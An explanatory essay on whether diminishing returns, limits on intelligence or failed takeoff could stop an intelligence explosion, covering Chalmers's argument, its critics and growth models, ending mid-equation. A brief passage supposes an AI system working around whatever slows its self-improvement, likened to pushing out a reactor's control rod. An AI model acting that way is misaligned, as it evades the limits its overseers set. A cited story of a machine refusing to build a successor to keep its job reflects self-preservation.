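# Diminishing returns, limits on intelligence and failed takeoff: could they prevent an intelligence explosion?

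## The argument for an intelligence explosion and three ways it could fail

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of AI systems is better than the last at designing the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in the 1960s. Many writers call the same event "the singularity", but it doesn't require a singularity in the mathematical sense, where some quantity goes to infinity in finite time.

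Recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion. It could go on for decades without speeding up progress. Whether it turns into an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how much room for improvement there is.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, already expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to start designing a better one. The classic statement of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines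 than people can. Since people designed it, it could also design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition.

Good did not specify how much better each machine would be than its maker. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". This amounts to assuming that the difficulty of improving a machine does not rise steeply just above the human level, and Good offered no argument for that assumption.

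He had considered the opposite possibility, though. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined that machines might turn out "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating, and writing uninspired music, with a ceiling on their intelligence well below that of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. (He also guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1965 had moved to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The dates were wrong, but they were guesses about when the first machine would arrive, and the argument is about what happens after that.)

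### Speed is not intelligence

People often conflate Good's argument with a second one, about how fast machines think. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by computer designers, and that the designers are then replaced by programs of equal ability running on the computers. After two years the speed doubles, so the programs do their next two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The infinite series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

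The idea of such a speed explosion goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The series of halvings is a later popular version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. When Solomonoff wrote, the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the research community. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, and they are as good as people, the community has doubled and the price halves every two years. Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still. Solomonoff counted from the point when ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars. Assuming spending of 10 million dollars a year, he got an "infinity point" about 11 years later. A tenfold cut in spending only delays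 it to 21.5 years.

He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before it, and the doubtful assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. He instead made the more limited prediction of a research community with at least a hundred times the capacity of the human one.

In this model, the amount of thinking grows even if each of Solomonoff's machine researchers is only as clever as a human one. An exchange from 1996 shows why the difference between more thinking and smarter thinking matters. On a mailing list for technological enthusiasts, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that "recursive Moore's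 Law" would outrun the difficulty however the task scaled (Moore's law being the regular doubling of computer power). Hanson (1996), in a message under the same title, replied the next day, "Computer power does not equal smartness." Hanson had the stronger argument, because a faster mind only reaches sooner what it would have reached anyway, and doubling processor speed doesn't guarantee that it would ever have found the design for a smarter mind.

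### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's paragraph apart and rebuilt it as an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, and uses three terms:

- AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. (In ordinary use the word covers far less capable systems too.)
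- AI+ is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are much more cautious estimates than those of most of the idea's enthusiasts. Every premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has.

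Chalmers argues that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and because blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a reliable way to make human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, since doing it better does not produce geniuses. In contrast, people can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

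The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument proper. Suppose people have an intelligence score of 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110. If that machine is also at least 10 per cent better than they are at designing intelligent systems, then the best machine it can build scores at least 10 per cent more than 110, which is 121. That machine can build one that scores at least 133, and so on. The argument depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

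The thesis only has to hold for some kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which Chalmers sets for illustration at a hundred times the human level. It also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Another ability, such as programming, can take its place if having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it.

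Whether intelligence grows by a steady or a shrinking percentage depends on the scale used to measure it. If a score rises by 10 per cent every generation, its logarithm rises by the same fixed amount each time, so the logarithm's percentage gains shrink, although nothing about the machines has changed. Chalmers deals with this by allowing only scales that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. That is reasonable, but it leaves the thesis somewhat imprecise, and it means that a claim of constant or falling returns to intelligence is incomplete until someone specifies what the returns are measured in.

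The thesis also assumes more than it may appear to. After a teacher at one of Chalmers's talks noted that the same reasoning might apply to teaching, Chalmers spelled out the parody in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit in any case. AI design may well be different from teaching, but the form of the argument doesn't show that it is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its leading philosophical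 defenders, including Chalmers, have not supported well enough.

### What could go wrong

Chalmers summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity" and groups the possible obstacles by which of the three parts each would rule out.

A correlation obstacle occurs when one ability explodes but the abilities people care about do not grow with it. Programming ability, for example, might feed on itself and increase rapidly while the ability to solve scientific problems, win wars or make peace stayed roughly where it was.

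A manifestation obstacle arises when systems can build better successors but don't. A nuclear war might set technology back, or energy or money might run out. People might decide to stop, or governments might stop them. The machines might lack the motivation to build successors. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or a contrary motivation, is the most likely obstacle to a singularity.

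Structural obstacles are those that would remain even if everybody wanted an intelligence explosion and nothing interfered. With such an obstacle, no ability would keep amplifying itself, because of what intelligence is like or how hard it is to build. What follows covers only these obstacles. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that a shortage of resources could be structural or not. A factory fire that delays a delivery of chips is bad luck, but a chip shortage is structural if it arises because each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

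He distinguishes three structural obstacles, which the scores from the last example can illustrate. Limits in intelligence space (the range of all possible minds) would mean that no system can score much above 100, or much above whatever the first AI+ scores. Failure of takeoff would mean that a score of 300 is possible, but people who score 100 cannot build anything that scores higher than they do. Under diminishing returns, people do build a system that scores 110, but that system can only build one that scores 115.5, and the gains keep shrinking.

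The three possible failures overlap, as Chalmers says. Machines approaching an upper limit on intelligence would show diminishing returns along the way, so an engineer involved in the process might have trouble telling whether the limit was near or progress was only temporarily difficult. A failed takeoff might also be temporary. Good joked in 1962 that the limit on machines might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Chalmers doubts that any of the three would prevent an explosion, but he considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious.

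### What shrinking gains add up to

He illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations follow, and almost all of that increase comes in the first five. If every generation gained 10 per cent, intelligence would pass 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation. The table gives both series, starting from a human score of 100, and an intermediate one in which returns diminish more slowly, with each gain nine-tenths of the one before.

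| Generation | Each gain half the last | Each gain nine-tenths of the last | Constant 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 119.9 | 121 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 129.6 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 187.6 | 259.4 |
| 49 | 121.4 | 263.6 | 10,672 |
| No end | 121.4 | 265.1 | no limit |

All three series begin with the same 10 per cent gain. After two generations, the gentler series is only about one percentage point behind the constant one. In the long run, the gentler series levels off at 2.65 times the human level, while the constant one grows without limit.

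Shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling either. Suppose the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, each equal to 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation. The first two match Chalmers's example, but the total never levels off. It would eventually pass a hundredfold, after roughly 60 billion billion generations. Diminishing returns can therefore cap the process or merely slow it, depending on how fast the gains shrink, and a slow enough process is not an explosion even if it has no upper limit.

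The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers, arguing that increases that shrink exponentially reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, which rules out such a series. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems can keep taking steps of that size, as the proportionality thesis claims. Chalmers acknowledged this, writing that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on that thesis.

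How long an explosion takes also depends on generation time, which is the time for one round of improvement, from an AI system to the better one it helps to build. At one year per round, 49 rounds of 10 per cent take about half a century, and at one month they take four years. Chalmers combines the intelligence and speed explosions by supposing that each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If the laws of physics allowed it, speed and intelligence would then both pass every finite level within four calendar years. With his diminishing gains instead of a constant 10 per cent, there would still be infinitely many generations in four years, but the machines would end up only 21 per cent more intelligent than people. They would be enormously fast, which might change the world a great deal, but they would be nowhere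 near as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

We therefore need evidence on three questions. Can systems at or near the human level build something better than themselves? If so, does progress accelerate, or do the gains from each generation shrink faster than the time between generations? And where does the process stop?

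## Philosophical arguments for and against the three obstacles

Chalmers's argument also has a formal version, which shows where each obstacle would make it fail. G is a system's level of some ability that helps in building intelligent systems, such as programming. G′ is the highest G of anything the system could create. The argument requires two conditions. First, people's G′ must be higher than their own G, so that they can build a better designer than themselves. Second, if one system's G exceeds another's by some ratio, its G′ must exceed the other's by at least the same ratio, which is the proportionality thesis again.

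If takeoff fails, people's G′ is no higher than their G. With diminishing returns, people can build a better designer, but each generation improves on the last by a smaller ratio. A limit in intelligence space could cause either problem. A limit at the human level would block the step from AI to AI+, and a somewhat higher one would block the step from AI+ to AI++.

### Is there room above the human level?

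The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) makes the best case for a nearby limit in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, although he doubts that there is one. He starts with tic-tac-toe, which has a perfect strategy, so a player who knows it gains nothing from being smarter. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computing to carry out. Hutter had earlier helped to extend the idea of a perfect strategy beyond games by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives every agent a score between zero and one. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems could get closer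 and closer to it.

On this measure intelligence has an upper bound, and the bound's importance depends on how far below it people are. Hutter thinks they are probably far below it, though he admits he can't rule out that people are "already near-optimal goal achievers", since behavior that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the right goal. He also points out that a small difference in score could have large consequences. Among agents close to the maximum, the one that is very slightly better might win every contest, as in a sprint.

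Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached, or come close to, an upper bound on intelligence. He gives a better version of this argument in his 2012 response to commentators. McDermott had granted that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilization were also the highest possible level, and Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if the two were even close. I think this is a fairly convincing reason to expect some room above us, because a species that starts building a civilization as soon as it can will have close to the minimum intelligence needed. But superintelligence needs a lot of room, and the argument doesn't show how much there is.

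The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a series of AI systems could never reach superintelligence, because ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which evidently includes very different levels of intelligence.

Chalmers thinks that even if people are near the limit of intelligence, greater speed and numbers could still produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being, he says, would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not as far as we are above mice. A limit on intelligence would therefore limit how far an intelligence explosion could go without preventing a very large change.

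### Can people build something better than themselves?

Takeoff could fail if Chalmers is wrong that human-level AI will come from an extendible method. Brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior, is the clearest example of a method that might not be extendible. Past a certain point, making the copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent. If emulation were the only way to make AI, we might reach human-level AI but never AI+. Chalmers answers that emulations would still help find another method, because researchers could run them fast, run many at once, or modify them.

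The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. This seems wrong, since artificial evolution and machine learning can produce systems that nobody fully understands. Chalmers made the same point in 2012, and the history of machine learning since then supports him.

A more serious worry is that improvement could stop at a local maximum. Suppose each possible design is a point in a landscape, and its height is its intelligence. A designer who makes only small changes, and keeps those that lead uphill, will eventually reach a peak from which every small step leads down, even if there are much higher peaks elsewhere. Human-like minds might be on such a peak. Chalmers replies that the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, and a design is stuck only if no change in any of those directions improves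 it. He adds that designers can also notice a promising region some distance away and go straight there, which he calls "hill-leaping".

The point about dimensions makes a trap less likely but doesn't rule one out, and Chalmers concedes that some regions may be impossible to reach by either method. Hill-leaping also assumes part of what it is supposed to show. It requires designers to recognize a better design before they build it, and people may not be able to do that for minds above their own level. But as Chalmers told McDermott, the step from AI to AI+ only requires a method that extends a little way, and more intelligent systems can then find new methods.

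The loop also doesn't have to begin with human-level AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples of AI systems that have already found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Humans direct this research, so the examples don't show that an AI system can build a better successor by itself, but they are strong evidence that AI can contribute something to the process.

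### Chollet's argument from situation

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, gave a different reason to expect a failed takeoff in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always part of a situation made up of a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He wrote that a smart human who grows up in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that no individual human can build an AI because it takes a civilization. He concluded that superhuman AI systems couldn't develop AI greater than themselves either, "no more than any of us can".

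Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded under another name). One of Chollet's premises is that general intelligence doesn't exist, because of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with predictors of coin flips:

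- One predictor always gives a 73 per cent chance of heads. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance from the flips so far. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. It does about as well as the fixed predictor on the 73 per cent coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias.
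- A person can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would never do better on that sequence than giving heads a chance of one in three.

If every sequence were equally likely, no predictor would have an advantage over any other. But the real world is full of patterns, so we can sensibly call some predictors more general than others. I think the appeal to the theorem therefore fails.

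One objection to an intelligence explosion is that even the best minds depend on what their culture has accumulated. Yudkowsky responds with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who were coordinating online. These examples are good evidence that one system can outdo a large group, but weaker evidence about research. Go has exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, so a program can practice without any contact with the world, which isn't true of most science. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

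Chalmers had already given the better answer to Chollet in 2012, in reply to commentators who stressed embodiment and culture. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, the designers of AI can supply them. AI systems can use the same books and tools as people, and many of them can work together. Chollet may be right that no single mind could produce an intelligence explosion, but an explosion doesn't have to come from a single mind.

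Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human ability covers a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. So the achievements of the smartest people are poor evidence about the limits of machines. They don't support Yudkowsky's side very well either, because nobody knows how much a brain a hundred times larger would add.

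Even if takeoff failed at the human level, Chalmers's point about speed and numbers would still apply. Many copies of the best human-level systems could run faster than people and keep looking for a way past the obstacle.

### Diminishing returns and the Turing comparison

Diminishing returns would make the proportionality thesis false. Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible and the next gain may even be larger than the last, since a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says their design abilities differed relatively little, but the difference in what they designed was between "a computer and nothing of importance".

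Thorstad has two objections to the comparison. First, it covers a single moment in the history of computing, and an early one, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even if it is accurate for that moment, it doesn't show that the same returns continue over many generations. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. If the comparison is about design ability, it isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since his designs are a reason to think it was huge.

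Both objections seem right to me, and the Turing comparison also fails to test the proportionality thesis as the formal argument states it. The thesis is about how good the products are at designing further products, so a test would need the G of what Turing built and the G of what the average person built. Turing's computer could not design anything, and neither could anything the average person built, so both scores are zero and their ratio is undefined. The comparison does show that a modest advantage can decide whether an invention happens at all, but this is equally compatible with the proportionality thesis and with gains that shrink by half every generation.

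This leaves the thesis with little direct support. Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators' 26 contributions had focused on it.

### Do feedback loops speed up in practice?

Chollet thinks the history of feedback loops rules out an intelligence explosion. In a 2017 essay, he argued that recursively self-improving systems are everywhere. For example, better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and money makes more money. In practice, he argued, bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep such systems to linear or S-shaped growth, and science is his best example. He had already argued in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

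This is false as a claim about all such systems, and Yudkowsky's reply gives the growth of the world economy as a counterexample. He mostly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he wouldn't expect within a single unified agent. He doesn't argue for this explanation in his reply, and if progress is linear because problems get harder, a unified agent would face the same difficulty.

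Yudkowsky makes his own positive case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Brain size kept increasing over the last few million years of human evolution. According to MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky infers from this and the basic logic of population genetics that the marginal returns to a larger brain were increasing, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving as well. This counts against a general law that larger brains always bring diminishing returns. But these are returns in survival and reproduction, which natural selection rewards, not in the ability to design better brains.

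Hanson has been Yudkowsky's main opponent on this since the 1990s. In a public debate in 2008, Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the whole economy, so a single AI project would be unlikely to outgrow everyone else by improving itself. He thinks growth could still speed up greatly. As Hutter summarizes his view, the world economy once doubled every 250,000 years, then about every 900 years once farming was invented, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. A similar jump with superhuman machines could bring the doubling time down to a month or even a week. Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagree mostly about whether the returns would go to one system or to the whole economy.

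In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because cultural development and rising IQ scores would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade, or 90 points in 300 years at that rate. That might make people as intelligent as an AI+, but not as far above us as we are above mice.

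### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most thorough philosophical case for diminishing returns. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

He begins by showing how strong this claim is. At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. He says most advocates have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is even faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. Rapid growth also often stops. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that in a well-known model from 1960, it became infinite by 2026. It is now projected to level off at around 11 billion.

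He then gives five grounds for skepticism. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so it isn't enough that an intelligence explosion is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones go first, and each later catch takes longer. His main example is semiconductor research, where each doubling of chip capacity has required more research effort than the last. Replacing human researchers with AI would help somewhat, because machines, unlike people, don't struggle to master ever larger bodies of knowledge. But he argues that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so better researchers can't prevent it.

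Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to the whole process of improving AI, which includes mining materials, building factories and generating power. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers didn't speed up, progress would be perhaps 50 times faster. So even a strong believer in the intelligence explosion expects bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain. But a fiftyfold acceleration would still be enormous, and researchers can sometimes replace a slow step with a different method.

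Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into physical constraints eventually. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they carry too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. It seems certain that such constraints will eventually apply, but only a nearby limit would prevent an explosion rather than cap it. Forethought notes that if growth levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a model of explosive growth can be accurate over most of that range.

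Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. In games such as chess and in tasks such as weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware that grows faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need hardware that grows even faster.

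These arguments place a burden of proof on those who believe in an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has met it. The arguments aren't meant to prove that an explosion can't happen. Thorstad softened his tone a little over time, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper but "undersupported" in the published version, a claim that is easier to defend.

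### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument is in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it depends on a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic and there is an intelligence explosion.

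Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but thinks they don't support very much. The first brain emulation would probably be easy to improve for a while, better hardware would help, and an AI system could absorb the Library of Congress. But Thorstad remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has "only taken us so far". Other reasons, such as the suggestion that a single clever insight might suffice, seem to him to restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

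The only historical evidence concerns Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that AI systems have been doubling in capability about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling as his model requires. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since the research needed for each doubling of hardware rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and Bostrom's model wouldn't even give exponential growth.

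The part about effort is weaker than it seems, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling, and later doublings contain far more units. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold from 1971 to 2014. If each doubling took 18 times as much effort by the end, the effort per additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. For hardware, then, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense dropped almost as steeply as he assumed. If optimization power also rose in proportion to hardware, his formula would still give faster-than-exponential growth.

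Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence has not improved as fast as hardware. A chip with three million times as many transistors doesn't produce three million times as much research. The main question is how much additional research effort a given improvement in AI provides.

### More researchers instead of smarter ones

The strongest reply to Thorstad is that an improvement can lead to more research without making any system more intelligent. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and someone finds a way to run them with half the computing power. The same computers can then run twice as many of them. Forethought describes models like this, in which the number of AI researchers is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ideas get harder to find in these models, but progress still accelerates if the research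 workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

This reply makes the fishing comparison much weaker. The fish do get harder to catch, but every catch also allows more people to fish, and philosophy can't determine which effect is larger because that depends on the numbers. The reply also doesn't require measuring intelligence. Its drawback is that, strictly speaking, it describes what Forethought calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

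It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one AI would contribute as much as a thousand human researchers. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume in their main case that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. When they announced the paper online, a commenter objected that every new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while each AI would be an identical clone. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones, while copies of its best engineer would all be equally good and could retrain and come up with new ideas. The commenter agreed for a couple of copies, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots and be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini's argument is convincing for a modest number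 of copies, but the commenter's worry seems more serious for millions of them, at least if the copies don't really come to think differently.

Their paper also defends the singularity hypothesis by splitting it into a weak and a strong version. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities in important ways within a short time. This concedes a good deal to Thorstad, who argued against sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. But Chalmers's timescale was not extreme, since he allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and a doubling every two years gives a hundredfold increase in a little over 13 years. Thorstad's argument about hyperbolic growth therefore counts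 against Bostrom much more than against Chalmers.

### What explodes if only speed rises

Chalmers's fallback argument is that even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Hutter asks what would be exploding in that case. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the universe outside seems to slow down, and people there look slower to them but "not dumber".

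If only the minds speed up, however, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. But they also get less information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. In AI research, fast thinkers would have to wait for slow experiments. If the additional computing power runs more minds instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear relation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

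He also thinks that a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better software alone on a fixed amount of computing power, is implausible. But he offers little argument for this claim.

Chalmers replied that the inhabitants probably would notice something, because parts of their world would not speed up and because better algorithms would change how they think, not only how fast. He agreed that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Hutter suggests a way to draw it, at least in principle. If machines reached an upper bound on intelligence that was not far above us, outsiders could understand a slow-motion recording of them. If outsiders still could not understand it, something besides speed would have increased.

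## Mathematical models of a self-improvement loop

Mathematical models show which numbers determine whether extra AI researchers would more than offset the growing difficulty of research, though neither the models nor philosophical argument can supply those numbers. The models also show whether a given obstacle would stop self-improvement or only slow it down.

### Chain reactions

In the simplest model, each improvement to an AI system leads to k further improvements on average. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, which lead to 0.81 more, and the process dies out because the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to only ten. If k is 1.1, every round brings 10 per cent more improvements than the last, and the total grows without limit. The two cases can look fairly similar at the start, since the first five rounds give 4.1 improvements when k is 0.9 and 6.1 when k is 1.1.

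Whenever k is below 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − k). The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.99, so a loop that never takes off can still produce large gains. In Chalmers's strict version of a failed takeoff, k is zero. His series of halving gains is roughly a chain reaction with a k of 0.5.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. His example is the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,156 generations. Splitting uranium atoms release most neutrons at once, but about 0.6 per cent come later, as the fragments break down. Fermi's reactor needed those late neutrons to get k above 1, and waiting for them meant that its output doubled every two minutes. If the immediate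 neutrons alone had given the same k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, only because each generation would have been shorter. An AI system that can improve by rewriting its own software is like a reactor running on immediate neutrons, while one that needs a new chip factory for each step is like a reactor that has to wait for the late ones.

Yudkowsky also describes a case where k is well below 1, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the return on research is only the logarithm of the work put in, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it adds that to the original 1,000, it gets 6.915, and the next round gives the same result to three decimal places. In this scenario, millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would accomplish only slightly more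 than one.

He points out that the analogy is limited, because uranium doesn't try to push a neutron-absorbing rod back out of the reactor. An AI system, or the company that owns it, can look for a way around whatever is keeping k low. So k may rise or fall as the process goes on.

### The growth exponent

Counting improvements treats them all as equal. The standard model instead follows a single quantity A, which measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, and makes the speed of improvement depend on it:

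dA/dt = c × A^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises, c is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however good the systems get. If p is 0.5, A grows as the square of time, so progress speeds up in absolute terms but the percentage gain per year keeps falling. If p is 1, the percentage gain is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage gain rises and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity.

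Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is the speed explosion that Solomonoff's idea led to. When p is zero, each doubling takes twice as long. Diminishing returns never stop progress in this model, however low p is. A negative p only makes progress slower and slower.

### Duplication and harder ideas

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models arrive at a value for p. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technological progress in general:

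dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

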